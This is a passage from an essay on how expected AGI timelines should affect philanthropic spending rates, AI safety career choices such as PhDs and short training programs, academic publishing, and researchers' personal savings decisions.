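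The best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year if the median AGI date is 2050. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a century away, donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years. These rates are averages over whole decades, because the model uses ten-year steps. Dickens equates 3% a year with 30% of the fund per decade, so 5% a year means spending about half the fund in ten years. The model can't show whether a donor who fears AGI in 2028 should spend most of that half in the first two years.

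In both models, a donor should spend faster when AGI is closer, but the models differ greatly on how much faster. Most of the gap probably comes from two assumptions. The first is that Dickens gives leftover money value after AGI. An earlier draft of his essay didn't, and the best plan in that draft was to spend a much larger share each decade and, in some conditions, 100% of the budget at a certain point. He changed this because a donor who can spend money on only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder has nothing else to spend on, and leftover money has no value.

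Second, Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose little by holding it until late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late rush is inefficient because spending ten times as much on research in one year produces only about twice as much research. Donors who wait also pay more for influence in their model, which Dickens leaves out. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to faster capital growth, which starts at 20% a year for Cook and Corlouer's funder, while Dickens's donors earn a market return.

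The assumption that research happens instantly is the less realistic of the two, as Dickens acknowledges, and correcting it would favour earlier spending. The value of leftover money is harder to judge. AGI might make the world so rich that charitable money hardly matters, or money might still give donors influence over what happens next. Dickens says the answer could meaningfully change how much to spend.

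AGI timelines also affect how a donor should spend on global health. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Cook separates projects that help immediately, such as pain relief, from those whose benefits build up over years, such as education. If AGI would end the later benefits or make them negligible, a donor who expects it soon should move some money towards pain relief. With a reliable one-year warning, the donor should spend everything on projects that help immediately.

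### The cost of having the wrong timeline

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken timeline. It compares a short timeline with a median of 2027 to a medium one with a median of 2039, which was then the Metaculus forecast. If a funder who was nearly certain of the medium timeline switched to the short one and changed its spending to match, its expected success would rise by 40%. Switching in the other direction would raise it by 20%. The worked example for the main model gives 35% instead of 40% for the switch to the short timeline.

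The 40% and 20% figures are better evidence that large errors in either direction are harmful than that one direction is worse, because Cook isn't consistent about which is worse. The figures suggest that it is worse to expect AGI too late, but he writes in his discussion that people who are wrongly confident of short timelines have the most to gain, especially when the problem is hard, because they spend money that could have grown for years.

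Changing the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference to the results, and a funder near 50–50 gained very little even from moving between 40% and 60%. Cook also thought that actual spending was too low even for the medium timeline, so the case for spending somewhat more didn't depend on knowing when AGI would arrive.

### What the largest funder has spent, and why

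Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, didn't follow any of these schedules. Its available money fell by about half in 2022, largely because Facebook's parent company lost value, and had recovered half of the loss by early 2024. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that it aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, which include AI, over the next few years. He said this depended on finding enough projects that met its standard of cost-effectiveness, which it had raised after FTX collapsed. He also said it had hired too slowly. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff making them had only doubled.

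A year later Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the 2024 rate of spending on technical AI safety research "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the organization had been slow to notice that better AI models were making this research more productive. Timelines seemed to be getting shorter, and he called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

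| Year | Technical AI safety research | All technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46–50 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | Over $1 billion expected |

The increase in 2026 was larger than Coefficient Giving's leaders had expected. In the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might do more good by creating organizations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. That plan works only if AGI arrives late enough for them to grow. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

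Coefficient Giving has publicly tied its pace to timelines. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of that work explained the urgency. Her first reason was that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and her own timelines had shortened too. The organization had cut the number of approvals a typical grant needed, and had agreed to one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also had a team planning specifically for AI that arrives within a few years. But she didn't give a median date or say what share of assets to spend, and she thought most of the work was worth doing even if AGI is far away.

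Her second reason was that new donors may soon bring in much more money. Much of it depends on AI companies' stock market listings, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This is a reason to spend early regardless of when AGI arrives. If other donors will fund the best projects in 2028, a dollar saved until then will go to a weaker one.

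Coefficient Giving's grants to global health show how much this second reason can speed up spending, regardless of timelines. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell in 2026. In July it raised this to $1 billion, which Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described as a "one-off surge". Four months later it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed this to the money expected from future donors, the time charities need to expand, and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster. AGI wasn't among the reasons. The 2026 commitment to GiveWell's charities grew nearly sixfold within the year, while AI safety spending roughly tripled, so shorter timelines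 can't fully explain the faster pace.

Moskovitz and Tuna, the founders of Good Ventures, have also long planned to give their fortune away. In *Our Story*, they promise to continue until they have "moved the last dollar out the door", which they aim to do in their lifetimes. A fund that earns 7% a year can pay out about 7.5% of its starting value every year for 40 years, so this aim alone would justify a spending rate above Dickens's 5%. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview published by Stanford PACS, Tuna said that they were approaching a rate that would use up the money. She had once cared most about global health, but years of AI progress had made the urgency of AI safety "very real" to her as well.

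To compare Coefficient Giving with the models, we have to estimate what share of its money it spends, which takes some guesswork. Cook and Corlouer put its committed money at about $17.8 billion in 2021 and assumed that a sixth of it was for AI. Berger's figures imply roughly $13 billion in early 2024. Coefficient Giving (2025) said Good Ventures' assets had since risen by about half, which brings the total to roughly $20 billion. If a sixth was still for AI, the share of its AI money spent each year rose from under 3% in 2021 to about 8% in 2024, 11–16% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

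Cook and Corlouer recommended a rate of 30% for a 2030 median and medium difficulty. Coefficient Giving's true rate for 2026 is probably lower. It may now intend a larger share of its money for AI, and if that share is a third, the rate halves to 15%. Some of the money also comes from other donors, and some of the grants cover two or three years. Even so, its spending rate has risen from well below most of the rates in Cook and Corlouer's table to within the range. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on doing more. If so, spending faster would mean checking grants less carefully, which none of the models accounts for.

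### When the fund itself grows as AGI approaches

All of these models treat investment returns as unrelated to the date of AGI. That assumption fits AI safety funders poorly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation have much of their wealth tied to AI. If investors come to expect AGI sooner, these funders get richer just as they have less time left to give.

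The effect on the simple model depends on when the gains arrive. Suppose the portfolio still returns 7% on average but doubles in the year AGI arrives, when money is already useless to the donor. For the average to stay at 7%, the return in years without AGI must average about −3%, so a dollar saved for a year is worth $0.87 instead of $0.963. The donor should then spend faster or hold other investments.

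Investment gains are much more useful if they arrive a few years before AGI. Suppose that next year AGI will look either close or distant, with equal probability, and that a dollar does three times as much good if it looks close, the multiplier Levin used for the years before 2029. AI shares that rise 50% if AGI looks close and fall 36% if it looks distant return 7% on average. Saving in them is worth 20% more than saving in shares that return 7% in both cases. The advantage shrinks to about 5% if every other funder holds the same AI shares and the good done grows with the logarithm of total funding, as Berger assumes by default. All funders would have more money if AGI looked close, so each extra dollar would do less good.

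A fixed spending rate can also leave a fund with far too much money at the end. If a donor gives away 10% at the start of each year and the rest grows by 30%, annual giving rises by 17% a year, which looks like a rapid expansion. But after five years the donor has given away 70% of the original sum and still holds more than twice that sum. If AGI arrives then, about three quarters of the money is unspent. To avoid this, the donor has to raise the percentage as well as the amount. Cook and Corlouer's model gives another reason to raise the percentage. In the model, a funder that starts with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year, because it has enough to reach the steep part of the success curve quickly.

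The opposite danger is that AI companies crash. Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. If returns to funding are logarithmic, an 80% fall in everyone's funding would make each remaining dollar five times as valuable, so a donor with no AI investments could do an unusual amount of good. Another person replied that money might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because a crash would suggest that AGI is further off. Even then, organizations that had expanded because they expected budgets to rise would still have salaries to pay.

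## Should someone start direct work now or train first?

Someone entering AI safety faces much the same choice as a donor. She can start direct work now, or spend years on a doctorate or a government career in the hope of doing much better work later. She can also recruit and teach others to do the work. If AGI arrives before her training or recruiting produces results, most of what she invested is lost.

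### When training pays for itself

Suppose, as in the simplest model of giving, that only work done before AGI counts. Training then pays if:

(g − 1) × B > (1 − f) × A

A is the expected number of years before AGI that fall during her training, and B is the expected number that fall after it. While training, she does a fraction f of the work she would do in a job. After training, she is g times as productive as she would have been without it. The left side is the extra work that training makes possible, and the right side is the work she gives up to train.

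The example is a graduate who could start a five-year PhD at the beginning of 2027 and would work until the end of 2046 either way. The table uses Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 (median 2030) and Ord's own (median 2038), both taken from Ord's essay for Forethought. The essay gives only a few points on each curve, so the expected years are approximate.

| Timeline | Expected years before AGI, 2027–2031 | Expected years before AGI, 2032–2046 | Gain needed if the PhD years produce nothing useful | Gain needed if they are half as useful as a job |
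|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI before 2047 | 5 | 15 | 33% | 17% |
| Median 2038 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 57% | 28% |
| Median 2030 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 92% | 46% |

On Kokotajlo's distribution, AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive before she graduates. But about half of the working years she can expect before AGI come after graduation, so a PhD that doubled her productivity would still be worth doing. If she planned only around the 2030 median, she would wrongly conclude that the PhD was worthless.

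The table gives every year of work equal value, which favours training. Suppose instead that work does three times as much good if AGI arrives before she would have graduated, the multiplier Levin used for the years before 2029. If she does no useful work during the PhD, the gain she needs rises to about 70% with the 2038 median and 160% with the 2030 median. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts earlier since then, so anyone who agrees with them would need a still larger gain.

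### Do timelines matter much for a PhD?

Much of the disagreement about PhDs is about f. Doctoral students spend most of their time on research, and some of it matters before they graduate, though people often picture a doctorate as five more years of school. If a student gets as much done as she would in a job, she gives up nothing, and the PhD is worth doing under any timeline so long as it makes her better at all. Her fit with a particular supervisor and project can also affect her output more than the differences between the rows of the table. Some people conclude that the decision depends little on when AGI will arrive.

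Others reply that f depends on timelines. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from larger versions of today's best models, which academics have trouble studying, so a student's research may be least relevant in that case. A second reply is that even if personal fit matters more for most individuals, shorter timelines should change the decision for people who are nearly indifferent, and the field should then have fewer PhD students. Both replies seem right, but the effect is limited. If f is one half, moving from the 2038 median to the 2030 median changes the answer only for people who expect a gain between 28% and 46%.

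Nobody in this debate has measured the gain from training first, and people with experience of PhDs disagree about it. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, argues that students learn slowly because feedback on a project can take months or years. It also argues that most papers have no effect outside academia, while researchers at a company can see which problems are urgent and put their solutions to use. The essay describes limited computing power as a medium-sized problem. Academics can test ideas on small models, but someone with a larger budget has to like the results enough to try the ideas on a big one. The essay adds that machine learning employers care little about degrees, and that the heads of interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

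The same essay accepts that a PhD can be the best option for someone who has tried and failed to get a job at a safety organization, or who needs a visa. A PhD also gives students the freedom to try their own ideas and watch them fail, which is how they learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave says he thinks this kind of training is undervalued for future research leads, who set a team's direction, and that most alternatives are much worse at producing them. But he doesn't recommend a PhD for most roles, and says that someone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments should become an engineer on a great team.

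A PhD student can also quit after one or two years, instead of staying for five, if AGI starts to look closer or a better job comes up. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) gives this as one reason to apply even when unsure. Applications take between a few days and a few weeks of work, and successful applicants have most of a year to decide. Marius Hobbhahn did something similar. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 essay by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, he paused a machine learning PhD, joined a short training program in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

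The option to quit a PhD early is worth less to someone who wants the degree itself. Government agencies often use degrees to judge technical ability, and universities require professors to have a PhD. For someone who wants one of those jobs, finishing four years of a five-year PhD may be little better than never starting.

### Short programs, and where their graduates go

The program Hobbhahn joined was MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies and safety nonprofits. MATS (2026) described its autumn program as ten weeks long, with housing, a stipend of $5,000 a month, and $8,000 a month for computing. Under the formula, ten weeks of training with no useful output is worthwhile if it raises later productivity by about 3%, even with the 2030 median. Hardly anyone therefore has reason to turn down a place because of timelines. But places are hard to get, as MATS's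 admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

By early 2026, 446 people had been through the program. MATS said that about 80% of alumni were working directly on AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. In 2025 it counted more than 200 pre-2025 graduates at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. These employment figures come from calls for applicants and don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

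A more detailed MATS report on one small group from 2024 gives less encouraging results. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but that December only 6% of the group were at technical safety organizations. Another 33% were doing independent research, and 17% had no job. A further 22% were in a PhD, so the short program hadn't replaced a PhD for them. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who did.

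Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, explained in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) why people can struggle to find work even though employers have money and want to hire. He said that safety teams had grown so fast that some managers supervised 10 to 20 people, and they were reluctant to add anyone who couldn't soon supervise others. Fellows with research experience also did much better at MATS than those without, so he thought many people should stay in academia and finish a PhD. He gave this advice while planning around a median AGI date of 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028.

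Kidd runs a training program, so he has an interest in training looking worthwhile, and MATS sponsors the podcast. But his point about managers is a good reason to value seniority even with fairly short timelines. A researcher who can lead a team lets an employer hire several juniors, so a few years' experience adds more than the improvement in her own research.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

Many people making this choice consult 80,000 Hours, which announced in March 2025 that it would shift its focus to helping people make the transition to AGI go well (80,000 Hours, 2025). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also advised on pandemics, nuclear war, factory farming and other causes. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They wanted to influence the transition before governments and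 companies settled on laws and norms, and thought they could help more people do the same.

The organization called this "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, which would leave those areas more neglected. One critic replied that if AGI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear and biological risks to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts. The critic wanted a separate organization for AGI, because newer groups couldn't quickly replace a general careers service that had taken thirteen years to build. A staff member hadn't ruled out a separate website, but felt the existing one didn't convey how urgent AI was. They also acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose the usual audience and "might even reduce our impact on AI".

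80,000 Hours gave up some of its ability to reach people who don't yet care about AI, which will look like a serious loss if AGI comes late. Its advice to individuals was more cautious than its own strategy. It suggested that they check whether their plans fit their AGI timelines and consider projects that produce results sooner, but said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

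Benjamin Todd, the organization's co-founder, gave more specific advice in an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026. He plans around three scenarios:

- People at the leading companies are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

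Todd thinks established people can concentrate on the first scenario, because more training would add little to what they can already do. In that scenario, AGI might arrive before a new college student graduates, but the student could do far more in the second. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position can help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore suggests that most people plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later than in the earliest scenario, though with more urgency than they needed ten years ago.

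She should aim for the year that maximizes her ability to help times the leverage of work on AI times the probability that AGI arrives around then. A later year is better as long as her ability is growing by a larger percentage than leverage times probability is shrinking. He describes the best year as the point where her rising ability crosses the falling leverage, which isn't quite right because where two curves cross depends on the units used to draw them.

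The decision depends at least as much on her chance of promotion as on her timeline. If she produces nothing useful during the ten years she spends working her way up, from 2027 to the end of 2036, she would have to end up about 3.6 times as productive as she would have been otherwise with the 2030 median, and about 2.7 times with the 2038 median. Todd's guess of 10 to 100 times is well above both, and large enough to outweigh most differences in timelines. But many people who spend ten years in government never become influential. If one in five become ten times as productive and the rest gain nothing, the average is 2.8 times, which isn't enough with the 2030 median and only just enough with the 2038 one. The gain she needs is smaller if she does some good as a junior official.

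Some roles don't require long training. In the same interview, Todd said that organizations he considers effective are short of people in operations, communications and policy, and that people can move into these jobs in a couple of months without a background in AI. His plan for doing so, as summarized by his interviewer, Qureshi (2026), begins with eleven essential readings and an introductory course. The newcomer then asks people at target organizations what would make her a strong candidate in three months, and completes a project she can show to employers. Someone who already has the right skills from another field has little reason to train first under any timeline.

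### Slow projects that paid off

Ord thinks people in AI safety undervalue work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising through a large organization. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill started in 2009 and whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. Another is Dafoe's effort to found the field of AI governance.

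Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now counts it among the best things he has done, and many people working on the largest risks have told him it inspired them. Some career histories in Bergal's essay support this. Kidd turned to AI risk after reading the book while studying for a physics PhD. Gabriel Wu received a copy when he arrived at Harvard, later led the student AI safety group there and now works on alignment at OpenAI.

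These cases show how much slow projects can achieve, but they are poor evidence of how often such projects succeed, because Ord chose ones that did. They also began when nearly everyone expected AGI to be further away, so the risk of finishing too late seemed lower.

The benefits of starting direct work early can also take years to appear. Todd recalls that in 2015 or 2016, after OpenAI was founded and DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a Go champion, 80,000 Hours made a small call for people to move into AI safety. Those who did are now often senior in the nonprofits, research teams and governments working on it. Todd stayed to build the effective altruism movement, whose members could switch to whichever cause later looked most pressing, and he almost wishes he had moved too. Because the field was so young, starting work helped people gain seniority, so they gave up less by skipping formal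 training than the formula implies.

### Recruiting and teaching others

Bergal argues in her essay that too few people choose to recruit and train others. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote the rest of their career to AI safety nearly doubles what she would have achieved alone. Bergal thinks many people now joining established research and policy organizations would do more good by founding or helping to lead a training organization. Her team at Coefficient Giving, which funds this kind of work, gave away over $150 million in 2025.

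Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, and 60% named at least one program or organization that her team funded. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). This is good evidence that such programs reach people who go on to do the work, but weaker evidence that they caused the choice, because respondents were judging their own motives and the survey left out people whom the programs failed to persuade.

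Recruiting is still a good use of time under short timelines if newcomers learn quickly. Suppose someone spends 2027 recruiting, and a recruit becomes as productive as she is at the start of 2029. With the 2030 median, the recruit can expect about 5.6 working years before AGI. The recruiter can then expect to add at least as much work as she gave up if her year has at least a 17% chance of bringing in one person who wouldn't have come otherwise. With the 2038 median, the threshold is 9%.

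One commenter on Bergal's essay, whose median forecast is 2028, guesses that half of those who start in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability, and would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Another replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, so short timelines are mainly an argument against programs for high-school students. The first commenter's objection is also weaker for policy and communications, where people need less research skill to be useful.

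Recruiting could also do harm if trainees go on to make AI more powerful. In the same discussion, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on advancing AI capabilities. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how much harm the one working on capabilities does, and people in the discussion disagreed about this.

### Leaving universities and peer review

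Short timelines can also push researchers away from universities and academic journals. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, reports that much of the work has moved to companies and nonprofits. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds many of those nonprofits. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel "We can't be standing around writing." Hobbhahn complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often.

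Timelines are only part of the explanation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that without access their work can feel less relevant. The belief persists even though some company employees say they have little more access than academics. In 2023 Krueger said he had asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and didn't know how to write machine learning papers, neither of which has much to do with urgency. Their third reason, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, is more closely related to it.

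Machine learning researchers now generally post papers online before review, whatever their timelines. Gleave says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says universities aren't short of students who want to study AI safety. The drift away from academia is clearest among researchers who could get jobs at companies or well-funded nonprofits, where the pay and computing power are far better.

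When safety researchers stop submitting papers, they lose criticism from people outside their own circle. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of AI "scheming" with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which experimenters read too much into what the animals did. They noted that a small, close-knit group that expects AGI soon had written most of the scheming papers, and warned of groupthink.

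The field may also crowd into a few popular lines of research, because its members share funders, offices and friends. And it gives up some public trust. Most Americans are confident that scientists act in the public interest, and scientists earned that confidence partly through peer review and long training. A warning that AGI is close will persuade fewer people if its supporters have published it only on their own forum.

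Peer review in computer science has serious faults of its own. Reviewing is unpaid, and some overworked academics hand it to ChatGPT. Moving to a company doesn't guarantee research freedom either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers mainly for how they would look, and that these reviews influenced which projects people started.

Short timelines are a good reason to post results quickly, but a weaker reason to skip peer review. Researchers can post a paper online and submit it to a conference at the same time, so readers don't have to wait. Writing the paper properly and answering reviewers takes perhaps a few extra weeks. That time is well spent if companies or governments might act on the finding within a year or two, because review can catch a serious mistake.

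## Do safety researchers live and plan as if they believed their timelines?

A researcher who leaves a PhD for an AI company may expect AGI soon, or may just want the salary. Skeptics often look for clearer evidence in people's private lives. They ask why she still pays into a pension if she thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and either kill everyone or make everyone rich. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices, rather than her words, imply about her beliefs and values.

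### What the test needs

The test works only with a choice that sincere and insincere believers would make differently. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) gave such a choice to followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping, who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. To them, money would be worthless after that date. In the weeks before it, the economists offered each follower $5 at once or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, and asked how large the later sum would have to be. All but one of the 23 followers turned down every later sum below $500. The economists asked the same question of 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't set a date for it. Half of the Adventists would wait for $7 or less.

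The Adventists' answers indicate roughly how much extra money people want for ordinary waiting. After allowing for this, Augenblick and colleagues calculated that the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The followers chose in private, so they had no audience to impress, and anyone only pretending to believe would have given up real money.

This design would reveal very few researchers' AI timelines, because they usually spread their probability of AGI over decades and money may keep its value after AGI. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that money will be worthless before the later payment arrives, and is otherwise as patient as the typical Adventist. She would want $8.75, compared with the Adventist's $7. The Adventists' answers varied far more than that, with an average of about $20, so hers wouldn't stand out. Only someone nearly certain of an early date should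 behave in an obviously unusual way.

The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had about a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years or so. Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education. The answers would have been informative given how certain he was, but the professor avoided the questions. Bloom guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

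### Retirement saving

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article (Wong, 2025), reports that Nate Soares doesn't put money into a 401(k) retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. He expects AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw on the money, if people are still here.

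Hendrycks had given a different reason two years earlier, in Marketplace's 2023 report *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. He said he wanted money he could get at quickly if AI led to armed conflict or another disaster. Someone with that worry might save as much as anyone else but keep the money outside a 401(k). Soares and Hendrycks were also speaking to journalists as heads of organizations that warn the public about AI, so they had an audience, unlike Camping's followers.

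In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author recalls an alignment researcher telling them at a London party in the summer of 2022 that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into their pensions, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need the money. The story is secondhand and written from memory, and the post doesn't name the employer. Some readers replied that they were still saving for retirement. Another regretted every dollar in their Australian pension after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, both released in February 2024.

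An OpenAI employee wrote in early 2024 that they would need their savings within three years, by which time they thought the chance of AGI would reach about 50%. They planned to donate much of the money, some of it to help AGI go better. Such a person could reasonably save a great deal but avoid a retirement account, because the money has to be available before AGI arrives.

### Family, homes and health

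Some people say that their timelines have changed much bigger decisions. One parent on the Effective Altruism Forum put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely when their timelines shortened sharply in 2020, although both parents badly wanted one. Someone else sought counseling after their expected date for AGI moved about 20 years closer within a few months, which they compared to a terminal diagnosis, and was helped by antidepressants. They changed careers to work on AI, gave only to causes that reduce existential risk, threw more parties and spent more freely, but were still saving for retirement.

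People who expect dramatic change can still disagree about whether to have children. On LessWrong, a parent of four says AI risk wouldn't stop them from having children. Another parent doesn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thinks she will more likely than not have a very satisfying life. Whether to have a child depends on how good someone expects the world to be after AGI, which their timeline alone doesn't determine.

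Marketplace also interviewed Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon. They weren't saving for their children's college, though the children were eight and six, and they were spending more on vacations. This is fairly good evidence that they expected AI to change education within about ten years, because most parents in their position would save. The same report describes Joshua Clymer, who left Columbia University for the Center for AI Safety. His decision is weaker evidence, because he expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades but already had the kind of job he wanted.

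Others carry on much as before. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) drew only a few answers. One person tried to stay sane and take each day as it came, and another recommended "99% business as usual" for several years. A third loved his job and his family and saw no need to change anything, but thought his parents' houses in a Swedish forest would be a good place to survive a catastrophe. These discussions contain little else about housing. In the thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a newly qualified doctor from India had entered medical school already knowing about the risks from AI.

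When Yanni asked a similar question, someone who had dropped everything in 2021 and moved across the Pacific to join Anthropic replied. That person still advised saving for retirement, partly because AGI might come much later than expected. Whether this person seems to believe in short timelines depends on whether we judge by the move or the retirement advice.

All of these are anecdotes. People chose whether to reply, and those whose lives had changed a lot may have been more likely to do so. Most respondents gave no probability for AGI by a particular date, so nobody can check whether their choices fit their beliefs.

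### What continued saving shows

David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, suggests that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and save that percentage of what they would save in a normal world. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives a bit more than a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, so someone who agreed with him and planned to retire in 2050 would save a little over a tenth of the normal amount. On Ord's distribution, they would save roughly a third.

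The rule probably sets savings too low. Denkenberger's first calculations suggested that people would need to save somewhat more to have the usual level of confidence that their money will last. He also makes exceptions for people whose employers contribute generously and for those who expect AI to take their job soon. Still, a sincere believer following his rule would keep a pension, so an outsider would need to know how much she pays in before drawing any conclusion.

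She might also use a retirement account for the tax advantages. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who often writes about effective altruism, argues that these accounts are often worthwhile even for people with short timelines. The money is easier to reach than most people think, since savers can usually withdraw some of it early. It also has some protection from bankruptcy and lawsuits, and many means tests don't count it. In one of his examples, a saver sets aside $100,000 of income, which grows to 2.6 times its size before tax, and withdraws $152,000 well before retirement. This table shows how much is left in each type of account.

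| Where the saver kept the money | Left after withdrawing $152,000 |
|---|---|
| Pre-tax 401(k) | $46,000 |
| Ordinary investment account | $19,000 |
| Roth 401(k), which takes contributions after tax | $7,000 |

The pre-tax account does best even when the saver withdraws the money before retirement. This requires about five years' notice, because the saver must first move the money into another account and wait. One critic warned that a Roth account could seriously hurt someone who pays the top tax rates and owns fast-growing AI shares. Early withdrawals of gains could cost 47% in federal tax and penalties, compared with 23.8% outside the account. Kaufman replied that he was recommending what works for most people over a range of possible futures. The choice of account depends heavily on tax brackets, so it is poor evidence of what someone thinks about AGI.

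Expecting AGI can be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore have a strong reason to build up wealth beforehand. Someone who expects her wages to vanish in 2030 but stocks to keep paying dividends might save half her salary.

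Timelines also change. Nikola (2024), in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, expected AGI in three years and ran workshops on how to prepare for it. By February 2026, Nikola's median had moved to the end of 2029. Anyone who had spent everything by 2027 because of the first forecast would have regretted it.

Some people on LessWrong reply that researchers lose little by not saving for a few years, because they can start again if they turn out to be wrong. They point to a story that staff at the RAND Corporation, a US defense research organization, stopped saving early in the Cold War because they expected nuclear war. Those researchers could presumably start saving again on good salaries. But compared with saving the same amount every year for 35 years and earning 5% after inflation, skipping the first five years leaves a person with 26% less at retirement. She can spend or donate the money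 in the meantime, so someone with short timelines could reasonably decide either way.

Continuing to save is therefore very weak evidence that a researcher doesn't believe her timeline. It is stronger evidence if she says AGI is nearly certain within ten years, expects it to make money useless, and saves as much as her colleagues with long timelines. Decisions about work that require sacrifice, such as 80,000 Hours' change of strategy or some employees' willingness to give up company shares, are probably better evidence of sincerity.

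A fairer test would be whether researchers with short timelines save less, on average, than similar researchers with long ones, because people who expect to die early do change their plans somewhat. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who wrote about AI and interest rates, reviewed some of the research. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learn later.

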